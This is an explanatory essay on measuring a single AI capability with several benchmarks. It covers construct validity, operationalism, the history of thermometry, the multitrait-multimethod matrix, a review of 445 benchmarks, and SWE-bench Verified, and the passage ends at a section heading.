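# Measuring one AI capability with several benchmarks

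## From a capability concept to a set of tests

AI evaluation is the study of what AI systems can do, how they behave and what effects they have. Much of it concerns capabilities, such as reasoning, working for hours without supervision or breaking into a computer. Evaluators can't determine these abilities by inspecting a model, so they give it specific tasks and record how well it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, buyers and governments cite benchmark scores to support claims about an ability that covers far more than any list of tasks.

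Most abilities that people care about have several benchmarks. For example, one evaluator might measure offensive cyber capability, roughly the ability to attack computer systems, with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Another might use a cyber range, a simulated network where the model attempts an attack of many steps. If one model does better on the capture-the-flag tasks and a different model does better in the range, the scores alone can't show whether one of the tests is faulty, the evaluators mean different things by "cyber capability", or the ability has several parts and each model is good at a different part.

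Anyone who measures one capability with several tests has to establish what concept the tests are meant to measure, how the tests are tied to it, and what a difference between their results means. Much of the vocabulary for answering these questions comes from political science and from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, because researchers in both fields had to measure abstract things long before AI researchers did.

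### Four levels between an idea and a score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes measurement as a process that moves through four levels. It adapts a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) presented in *Measurement Validity* to separate disputes about concepts from disputes about measurement.

The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people mean by a term. For offensive cyber capability, this includes guessing passwords, writing deceptive emails, finding flaws in software, shutting down a power grid, and coaching a beginner through any of these. The second level is the systematized concept, or working definition, which states what the concept covers and excludes. An evaluator might settle on "finding a security flaw in a given program and writing code that exploits it, without human help". This definition excludes writing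 deceptive emails and anything an attacker does after getting in.

The third level is the measurement instrument, which consists of the tasks, scoring rules and procedures for combining scores. A benchmark is a measurement instrument, and turning the working definition into one is called operationalisation. Applying the instrument to a model produces the fourth level, the measurements, such as "solved 31 of 50 tasks". The evaluator then has to check the scores and the instrument, and may revise the definition as a result. Wallach and colleagues add that the evaluator needs to say what larger population the test material comes from, since this determines how far a score generalises.

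In their view, machine-learning researchers often appear to jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models, go directly from broad definitions of a stereotype to a procedure that relies on crowdworkers. The definitions leave open whether a factually true generalisation about a social group counts as a stereotype. Each crowdworker had to decide, and they may well have decided differently, so it is hard to say what the resulting scores measure.

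Mathematical reasoning is a milder case. The benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath start from quite different ideas of the skill: MATH from "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath from AI's possible contributions to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues grant that such benchmarks usually come with some light definition, such as the accuracy of the final answer or of the steps leading to it. But benchmark makers often define the skill and choose the problems in a single step. A reader who objects to the result then can't easily tell whether to object to the definition of mathematical reasoning or to the problems.

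An unstated definition is also hard for people outside the field to criticize. A hospital's security officer may have good reasons to think that a definition of cyber capability should include deceptive emails. If the definition is only implicit in a task list and a scoring script, the officer is unlikely to notice that the evaluator left such emails out.

A benchmark can still be useful without a working definition. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also titled *Position*, point out that a leaderboard can rank models and drive progress without measuring any trait. These 50 tasks are enough to find out which model solves more of them, but a claim about cyber capability also requires a definition.

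### Where two tests can part ways

One background concept can yield several working definitions. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, gives the example of hate speech, which can be defined as speech that promotes violence or as speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A calm essay arguing that some group should not have full citizenship would probably count only under the second definition. Cyber capability could reasonably be defined as exploiting a flaw in a given program, carrying out a complete attack on a network, or helping an unskilled person to attack, and a model could do well by one definition and badly by another.

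One working definition can in turn yield several tests. An evaluator whose working definition is exploiting flaws in a given program could write new capture-the-flag tasks or collect known flaws from real software. Under the physicist Percy Bridgman's operationalism, the measuring procedure fixes the meaning of the concept, so these tests would measure two different concepts. In Wallach and colleagues' main example, the concept is text that demeans social groups, and the working definition is a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Either trained people or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can count these patterns in a model's outputs, which gives two instruments for one definition.

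So results can differ because evaluators use different working definitions or because they test the same definition in different ways. Only the first is a disagreement about the concept. If one evaluator defines the capability as exploiting a single program and another defines it as carrying out a complete attack, their rankings can conflict even when both tests measure what they were designed to measure. More testing won't resolve this conflict. The evaluators have to argue about which definition suits the purpose, and they may reasonably keep both.

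If the benchmarks define the capability in the same way, conflicting rankings probably come from differences in the tests. One test may have given the models better tools or more attempts, drawn its tasks from a narrow part of the definition, or used a scoring rule that rejects correct solutions. If there are few tasks, the conflict may also be due to chance. In this case, more data and a close look at the tasks help.

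This only works if the evaluators have written down their definitions. Wallach and colleagues note that when two instruments rest on different definitions, it is hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from the definitions, the instruments or both. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) met this problem when they compared 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. A low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks could mean that at least one is invalid, or that their makers understood reasoning in different but equally valid ways. The documentation is often too vague to tell which.

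### One underlying ability or several parts

Even when two tests share a definition of a concept, how closely they should agree depends on how that definition relates the concept to what evaluators observe. Psychometricians distinguish two main kinds of relationship.

In common-cause measurement (psychometricians say "reflective"), the concept is something real that produces the test results. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, use the example of melancholia. Tiredness and low mood tend to occur together because one condition lies behind both, and a questionnaire asks about each of them in order to get at that condition. Sühr and colleagues write the model for machine-learning readers as

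$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the score on test $i$, $\xi$ is the underlying ability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test responds to it, $\nu_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever else affects that test, including luck.

If the ability and all the scores are scaled to have variance 1, and the $\varepsilon$ terms of different tests are uncorrelated, the model implies that the correlation between two tests is $\lambda_1 \lambda_2$. Two good tests, each correlating at 0.9 with the ability, should then correlate at 0.81 with each other, while two poor ones at 0.5 should correlate at only 0.25. A low correlation therefore counts against the claim that both tests are good measures of one ability. Either there is no such ability, or at least one of the tests barely responds to it.

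In component measurement ("formative"), the tests cover parts that together make up the concept. The standard example, which Avila and colleagues also use, is socio-economic status, a combination of occupation, education, residence and income. A pay rise lifts a person's status and leaves their education where it was. The equation runs the other way:

$$\eta = \tau + \sum_i \gamma_i y_i + \delta$$

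The concept $\eta$ is now on the left. Each part $y_i$ contributes with a weight $\gamma_i$, $\tau$ is a constant, and $\delta$ stands for whatever the listed parts leave out. The parts can correlate positively, negatively or not at all, so a low correlation between them is no evidence against the measure. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies and which adds up five distinct signs that need not correlate.

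If several cyber benchmarks all reflect one ability, an evaluator who drops one of them mainly loses some precision. If they cover separate parts, such as finding flaws, exploiting them and moving through a network, dropping one changes what "cyber capability" means. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, describes how this can happen unnoticed. A researcher starts with a broad concept, removes the items that correlate weakly with the rest, and ends up with a reliable scale that keeps the old name but measures something much narrower.

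Averages also need more care when the scores measure components. Adding up scores makes sense under a common cause, since random errors tend to cancel. But Avila and colleagues warn that with components, a high score on one can be hidden by low scores on the others. A model that is excellent at finding flaws and hopeless at the other two skills could get the same average as one that is mediocre at all three, and a defender would want to know which model an attacker has. An evaluator also has to decide what the components are and how much each counts. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls this "measurement by fiat", which seems fair, though the evaluator can still give reasons for the decision.

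Correlations alone cannot show which arrangement holds. Components may happen to correlate. Tests with similar wording or the same method may also correlate for that reason alone, as Kruasom notes, and statistical models with quite different meanings can fit the same data equally well. The problem is worse for AI because nearly everything correlates. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, covering tasks as different as instruction following and paid professional work. Every pair correlated positively, with an average of 0.79 across 96 model configurations. Sühr and colleagues suggest that correlations like these might just reflect the amount of computation used to train the models. A high correlation between two cyber benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they measure a specifically cyber ability, though a low one would be rather informative.

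Some methodologists reject one or both arrangements. Kruasom reports the objection that component measurement confuses a concept with its causes. Income, for example, may help produce status without being part of it. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that both arrangements usually misdescribe psychological and social concepts, because there are generally several underlying causes, which a single variable can't represent. This is a good reason not to treat "cyber capability" as one quantity inside a model that makes attacks succeed. The objection matters less for deciding whether two tests should agree, and the distinction between the arrangements is still useful for that purpose.

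### Kinds of validity, and saturation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the concept the test is said to measure. It depends on the claim. For example, a capture-the-flag score may be decent evidence that a model can exploit small programs but poor evidence that it can take over a company's network. The other kinds of validity are best understood as different types of evidence for construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sorts them for AI evaluation roughly as follows.

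Content validity is how well the tasks cover the concept, with nothing important left out. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) names two ways to fall short. A test can miss part of the concept, as when a cyber benchmark contains only flaws in websites, or it can pick up something irrelevant, as when a model fails because it formats its answers wrongly. Content validity matters most in component measurement, where correlations say little about whether the set of tests is right. (Much of what checklists for benchmark makers ask about falls under this heading.)

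A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different concepts. If a new cyber benchmark correlates at 0.8 with an older one, but also at 0.8 with a test of general knowledge, the first correlation is only weak evidence that it measures cyber capability in particular. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends a more demanding approach, which checks a test against a network of expected relations between concepts.

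Criterion validity is how well the scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test. For a cyber benchmark, this might be whether high-scoring models go on to find unknown flaws in widely used software. Decision-makers often want this evidence most, but it is hard to get because somebody has to observe the outcome independently of the benchmark.

Another problem is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. As a working rule, Desai and colleagues excluded a benchmark if the gap between the top model and the median model, put on a common scale, was below 0.05. They excluded four of their 56 benchmarks this way. The rule would also exclude a test so hard that nearly every model fails it. Zhu cites *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, with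 older ones more likely to be.

A saturated test may still have good content, but it no longer distinguishes well between the best models. If every strong model scores between 97% and 99%, their order on the test is mostly luck, and it will match their order on other tests poorly even if all the tests depend on the same ability. When one of the tests is saturated, a low correlation among strong models is therefore weak evidence that the tests depend on different abilities.

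## Length and temperature: whether two procedures measure one quantity

Scientists understand length and temperature far better than AI capabilities, but even there they had to work out when two procedures measure the same quantity. Bridgman, the physicist behind operationalism, took the strictest view. His laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had produced before, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. According to *Operationalism* (2009), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, it is no surprise that Bridgman, who had to invent one new gauge after another, thought seriously about what a concept means where nobody can measure it.

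### Rods and light beams

*The Logic of Modern Physics* (Bridgman, 1927) starts with the lengths of ordinary objects. To measure a house lot, someone lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and counts how many times it fits. For a large piece of land, where this is impractical, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of it, and calculates the remaining distances from the angles. Unlike laying a rod on the ground, this calculation works only if light travels in straight lines and triangles made of light beams obey Euclid's geometry.

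Bridgman held that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations", meaning the steps people use to measure it. Measuring length with rods takes different steps from measuring it with light beams, so strictly there are two concepts, "tactual" and "optical" length, which ought to have different names. Physicists had found no numerical difference between the two, but Bridgman considered this only a practical reason to keep using one word.

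Bridgman treated lengths measured by different procedures as different concepts because two procedures may agree wherever anyone has tried both and still disagree somewhere else. Einstein's theory of relativity had recently given physicists an example. One way to measure the length of a moving street car is to climb aboard with a metre stick. Another is to station observers with synchronised clocks along the track, have two of them note where the ends of the car are at the same instant, and measure the distance between those points. The two methods agree for a car at rest, and at the speed of a real street car the difference is far too small to notice. Near the speed of light, the observers on the ground would measure a much shorter car than the person on board, who would find the usual length. Bridgman thought physicists would have been ready for this if they had asked earlier which procedures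 gave "length" and "at the same time" a meaning at high speed.

Even where two procedures overlap, the checks may be only partial. Carl Friedrich Gauss measured the angles of a large triangle on the ground and found that they added up to 180 degrees, within the error of measurement. This tested the geometry of the angles, but nobody had checked the sides of such a triangle with a metre stick, which Bridgman considered infeasible. For stars the procedures do not overlap at all, since no one can lay rods to them.

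### Objections to Bridgman, and what is left

The philosopher Bertrand Russell objected in 1928 that Bridgman's principle has absurd consequences. *Operationism again* reports his argument that if a ruler and triangulation give different concepts of length, then so do two rulers, and so does one ruler that the same person uses twice. To treat these as repeated measurements of one thing, we need a concept of length that is more than the procedure.

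Carl Hempel, another philosopher, argued in 1966 that the principle would multiply concepts without end and defeat one of the main aims of science, a simple and unified account of what we observe. If physicists had three ways of measuring length and four ways of measuring temperature, the law that a metal bar lengthens as it warms would become twelve laws, and it would be a mystery why all twelve look alike.

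Hempel saw science as a growing network of laws that connect concepts. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl had already proposed something similar for mental tests. Hempel thought that scientists should be free to change a measuring procedure to keep the network simple. For example, a metal measuring rod expands in the heat, so a careful surveyor corrects for its temperature. Most people would say that the correction makes the measurement more accurate, but a strict operationalist would have to say that it produces a different concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Donald Gillies's point that if a procedure defines its concept, the procedure is automatically valid. Every test would then have perfect construct validity, so the term would be useless.

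These objections seem to refute the claim that a concept is just a procedure. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that the original statement was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". But the warning about unfamiliar ranges doesn't depend on that claim. A defender of Bridgman can still insist that anyone who says two procedures measure one quantity has to show it. The procedures must at least agree where their ranges overlap, and extending the measurement into a new range needs its own evidence.

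The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood's attempt to measure the heat of kilns shows why. The kilns were hot enough to vaporise the mercury and melt the glass of a thermometer, so Wedgwood used pieces of clay, which shrink at high temperatures, and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to temperature. To connect this scale with the Fahrenheit scale, he used the expansion of silver, which he could measure at both the top of the mercury range and the bottom of the clay range. He calculated that one of his furnaces reached 21,877°F.

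The chemist John Frederic Daniell rejected such numbers using an argument that didn't require a thermometer. On Wedgwood's scale, silver melted at four and a half times the temperature of a red heat visible in daylight. But anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, with little more fuel or air. Wedgwood had linked the scales where they overlapped, but this was little evidence for the assumption about clay at higher temperatures. Daniell's rough knowledge of fires and fuel was better evidence about that range, although it gave no precise temperature.

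### Regnault's thermometers

Thermometers also disagreed at temperatures well below those of kilns. Instrument makers marked a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at 0°C and 100°C, but not in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, reproduces a comparison in which a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer 44 and a water thermometer 26 in the same conditions.

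At most one of the liquids can expand evenly with temperature, and it is hard to find out which. We want to know the temperature $X$, but we can see only the height of the liquid, $Y$. We need a law, $X = f(Y)$, to convert the height into a temperature. To discover that law by experiment, we would already need to know $X$, which requires a thermometer we can trust.

The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. If equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points are mixed in an insulated vessel, the temperature should be exactly halfway between them, which was 40 on De Luc's 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. This result favors mercury if we assume that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, but John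 Dalton and others denied this on the basis of their own theories of heat. The test therefore depended on a disputed theory that was itself hard to test without a reliable thermometer.

The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s. He stopped trying to prove that one type of thermometer showed the true temperature, and instead checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when their construction varied (Granados Mateo, 2026, *How scientists made temperature measurable*). Chang calls this agreement comparability. The test assumes only that a real physical quantity has a single value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the correct theory of heat is.

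Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass and found that they agreed at 100°C but disagreed at higher temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers, which infer temperature from the pressure or volume of a quantity of air, agreed better with each other. Regnault varied the density of the air in them, and two thermometers, one starting at about three-quarters of the other's pressure, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. He concluded that only air thermometers could be used with confidence above 100°C.

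This didn't show that air thermometers were correct, since all of them might have been wrong by the same amount. Nor did every gas give the same readings. Near 320°C, a thermometer filled with a different gas read almost three degrees below an air thermometer. Regnault was also somewhat lucky to get a clear answer. According to the NYU notes, several types of thermometer could have passed the test while disagreeing with one another, or none might have passed.

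Chang argues that science often advances from imperfect standards in this way, and calls the process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they can't fully justify and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the original. Regnault's air thermometers relied on mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the small amount of air in their thin connecting tubes, where mercury was accurate enough.

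Agreement between different types of instrument provides a kind of evidence that Regnault's test can't. In an example from Granados Mateo, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple (which measures temperature electrically), and all of them gave about −40°C. Each instrument had its own weaknesses, but it would be quite a coincidence if instruments that relied on air, alcohol and a pair of metals were all wrong by the same amount.

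### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Bridgman's ideas influenced psychology more than physics, and psychologists also developed one of the most useful alternatives to them. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) explicitly rejected the rule that every new procedure gives a new concept. They wanted researchers to measure each concept in at least two ways, as different from each other as possible, and to look for some, though not perfect, agreement between the results.

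They regarded any test as a combination of a trait, which is what the researcher wants to measure, and a method, which could also be used to measure something else. Scores on an honesty questionnaire, for instance, depend on both how honest people are and how they respond to questionnaires. To find out whether two questionnaires correlate because of their traits or only because they share a method, a researcher needs at least two traits and at least two methods.

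The researcher measures every trait by every method and puts the correlations between all the resulting tests in a table. In this invented example, an evaluator studies two abilities of AI models, exploit writing and long-horizon planning. The evaluator tests each ability once with short tasks and once in simulated networks, and gives all four tests to a large and varied group of models. The values in brackets are each test's correlation with a repeat of itself.

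| Invented correlations | Exploits, short tasks | Planning, short tasks | Exploits, networks | Planning, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits, short tasks | (0.95) | | | |
| Planning, short tasks | 0.50 | (0.95) | | |
| Exploits, networks | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.95) | |
| Planning, networks | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.50 | (0.95) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first provides evidence of convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. First, tests of the same ability by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate at 0.65. Second, this correlation should be higher than the correlation between tests that share neither ability nor method, which is 0.30. Third, it should preferably also be higher than the correlation between tests of different abilities by the same method, which is 0.50. Fourth, the abilities should be related to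 one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. This requirement is informative only with three or more abilities, because two give no pattern to compare.

The invented tests pass. The method affects the scores, since different abilities correlate at 0.50 when they share a method and at 0.30 when they don't, but ability affects the scores more.

To see how much more, suppose that each score is a sum of unrelated parts: one common to all four tests, one due to the ability, one due to the method, and a remainder. If each score has a variance of 1, the common part accounts for 0.30 of it, the ability for 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35, and the method for 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. This leaves 0.15 for everything else, including luck.

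Now raise the correlation between tests that share a method from 0.50 to 0.80, and keep the 0.65. The 0.30 has to rise too. Otherwise the three parts would be 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50, which add up to more than the whole. In general, if $v$ is the correlation for the same ability, $s$ for the same method and $b$ for neither, then in a table as symmetrical as this one

$$b \geq v + s - 1,$$

because the variance of a combination of scores can't be negative. So $b$ must be at least 0.45. Let it be 0.50. The ability then accounts for 0.15 of the variance and the method for 0.30, twice as much. A model's result on exploits in a simulated network would now be a better guide to its planning in the network (0.80) than to its exploit writing in short tasks (0.65).

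An evaluator with only the two exploit tests would have found a correlation of 0.65 in both cases and would probably have reported it as good evidence of validity. The evaluator would see the change only by also testing a second ability.

In most of the real data that Campbell and Fiske collected, scores depended more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured. In a 1937 experiment on rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as high as either measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box, a quite different apparatus. In another study, people's attitudes to their bosses in interviews correlated at −0.10 with their attitudes to their bosses on a checklist, so there was no sign that the study had measured that attitude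 successfully. The interviews also gave a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes to bosses and attitudes to fathers, which is therefore weak evidence of a general attitude to authority.

The common part is harder to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss an analysis of tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each with verbal and pictorial questions. Something common to all the tests accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the questions for 21.5%, and their subject for only 11.5%. The 61% could be real competence, perhaps from workshop experience. It could also come from the multiple-choice format that all the tests shared, or from differences in motivation. The same doubt applies to the high correlations among AI benchmarks. If the short tasks and the simulated networks depend on the same software for running commands, they aren't fully independent methods, and part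 of their agreement may come from that software.

The matrix has other limits. Noisy tests correlate less with everything, so a difference in noise can look like a difference in method. Correlations will also be low if the models are all about equally capable. And the matrix can show only that a test differs from tests of the other abilities it includes. Even if exploit writing is distinct from planning, it may be indistinguishable from general programming skill, which the evaluator didn't test.

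What counts as a method also depends on the purpose of the measurement. To work in a simulated network, a model must keep track of what it has done over many steps. This skill is part of the ability to attack a company, but it interferes with measuring exploit writing alone. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, which distorts most tests but is a trait that some psychologists want to measure.

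### Four readings of a difference

When model A beats model B on short exploit tasks but B beats A in a simulated network, the tests may measure different concepts or different parts of one concept. They may also measure the same part at different levels of difficulty or by different methods, or one of them may be faulty. Campbell and Fiske end with a similar list for cases where two methods do not agree, including the possibility that neither works.

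It makes sense to look for a fault first, since a faulty test can produce the same results as any of the other explanations. A good way to do this is Regnault's, which is to change details that shouldn't matter, such as machine names or the wording of the instructions, and check whether each test still gives the same ranking. This won't catch an error that repeats exactly, such as a scoring script that always rejects one valid kind of exploit. To find those errors, someone has to read what the models did and confirm that correct solutions get credit. If B stops winning after a repair, the fault explains its earlier win.

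Difficulty is fairly easy to separate from the rest. The evaluator can add tasks of intermediate difficulty in the same format and see how each model's success rate falls. If both tests depend on one ability, harder tasks may widen or narrow the gap between A and B, but they shouldn't reverse it. The exception is a chance reversal when one test is so easy or so hard that both models get nearly the same score. A reversal that persists over many repeats therefore suggests a cause other than difficulty.

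An evaluator can test for an effect of method by keeping the content the same and changing the setting. For example, the same vulnerable program can appear once as a short task and once on a machine inside the network. If A exploits it more often in the short task and B more often in the network, the setting is responsible. Giving both models the same tools and the same number of attempts may then show which feature of the setting matters. If A exploits it more often in both settings, the reversal in the original tests probably came from a difference in content, because the network test also requires other skills, such as choosing which machine to attack next.

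The two remaining explanations are that A and B are good at different parts of one concept, or that they are good at different concepts with the same name. In both cases, measurements of one ability by different methods would correlate more with each other than with measurements of the other ability, so a correlation matrix can't separate the two explanations. Only the working definitions can show whether exploits and planning are parts of one concept, covered by a single definition, or two concepts, each with its own.

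Hempel's concern with general laws also helps us judge whether a definition is a poor one. If successful attacks on real networks require both skills, and the two scores together predict success much better than either does alone, that is a good reason to keep a single concept with two parts. But if exploit scores predict how many flaws a model finds in published software, planning scores predict something unrelated, and no outcome depends on the combination, it would be clearer to follow Bridgman and use two names.

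## What each test must satisfy: 445 benchmarks reviewed and SWE-bench Verified examined

Comparing two benchmarks is informative only if each is a reasonable test of something. Critics doubted that well-known AI benchmarks met this standard before language models became popular products. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers treated a few datasets, such as ImageNet for images and GLUE for language, as measures of general progress. They compared this to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. They thought no dataset could measure an ability as general as "language understanding", because any dataset's contents are particular and limited.

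### The review

Raji and colleagues argued from a few prominent cases. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how common such problems are. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a list of questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring rule and the claims its makers drew from the results.

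Many of these questions call for judgement, and reviewers didn't always agree. Two reviewers each coded a random sample of 46 papers, with a mean kappa of 0.524 across 30 questions. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. In the version that Bean and colleagues used,

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $p$ is the share of papers on which the reviewers agree and $k$ is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 means that they agree on 76% of papers, when guessing would give 50%. This is modest agreement, so it would be a mistake to read much into a difference of a few percentage points between the figures below.

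Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Benchmark makers treated the concept as a combination of several abilities in 61.2% of cases.

Bean and colleagues found evidence for construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, though they counted fairly light evidence, such as an argument that the tasks reflect what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities. The last figure is the most worrying for anyone who wants to combine several tests of one capability, because for roughly two thirds of these benchmarks, readers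 would have to work out for themselves how the new test relates to existing ones.

The review misses some relevant benchmarks. GPT-4o mini, which screened the papers, agreed reasonably well with human labels on 50 of them, but no human saw the papers it wrongly discarded. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential.

### The recommendations as criteria

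Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from the review, each with a short checklist. Two concern whether a benchmark is relevant to the ability it is meant to measure. Its makers should define that ability precisely enough to build tasks from the definition. They should also state what the definition excludes, such as repeating a memorised answer in the case of reasoning, which helps when researchers can't agree on a definition. They should then explain why the tasks and scoring rule follow from the definition, and why the ability matters in real applications.

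The tasks should also not require unrelated skills. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, which is a separate skill. An evaluator can test formatting separately or allow retries. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems, was meant to test reasoning but also requires arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program evaluates.

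A benchmark's tasks should be representative because they are only a small sample of those its makers could have used. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, where the makers take whatever data is at hand. For example, problems on the AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues prefer random or stratified samples from a defined space of tasks, and note that a small set chosen this way can be more valid than a large one. They also recommend that makers who reuse an older dataset report its known weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.

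Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test material or something close to it. Benchmark makers can keep some tasks private and check models for prior exposure to the public ones. A benchmark can also lose validity without contamination. If developers spend years choosing the methods that raise one score, that score will tend to rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

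The remaining recommendations concern statistics and error analysis. Makers should report how many tasks the benchmark has and how uncertain the scores are. They should also read the failures to find out what caused them. If models fail mostly because they lack the ability being tested, that is evidence that the benchmark is valid, but if they fail for other reasons, it needs repair.

An evaluator can apply most of these criteria to one benchmark alone. A few require more than one: measuring the parts of a composite ability separately, comparing a benchmark with others that target a similar ability, and comparing a revised benchmark with the original. Bean and colleagues grant that combining measures can be useful when no single one is adequate, but their checklist includes little about what the combination must satisfy. Two benchmarks could each do well on the checklist and still leave the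 same part of a concept untested. They could also draw their tasks from the same source and so have the same flaws, which is roughly what happened in software engineering.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the change resolves the issue, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The change has to pass all of them.

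OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of its problems and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software issues. OpenAI also had a safety purpose, because its policy on dangerous capabilities treated autonomous software engineering as a key part of the "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy.

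SWE-bench Verified is clearly relevant to fixing issues, since its issues are real. It is less relevant to software engineering as a whole, which also includes designing systems, deciding what to build and reviewing other people's code. It is even less direct as evidence about autonomy, because someone else has already found and described the problem.

#### Would the projects accept the changes?

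Even for fixing issues, a project may not want a change that passes the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether each came from a person or a model. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects, and the changes addressed 95 of the 500 issues. Five models, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, had written the changes.

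Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

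Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. In other cases, the maintainers found that the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem in the issue. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a change after review, and METR thinks that better prompting might fix many of the problems. METR also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. This is weak evidence, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release.

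How much the 24-point gap matters depends on the working definition of the capability. If the capability is "writing changes that pass the project's tests", METR's result doesn't count against the benchmark. If the capability is "resolving issues to the standard that projects require", the scoring rule is too lenient. Under this second definition, METR's study is a rare example of criterion evidence, because the maintainers judged the changes independently of the benchmark's scoring program.

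#### Tests that reject correct solutions

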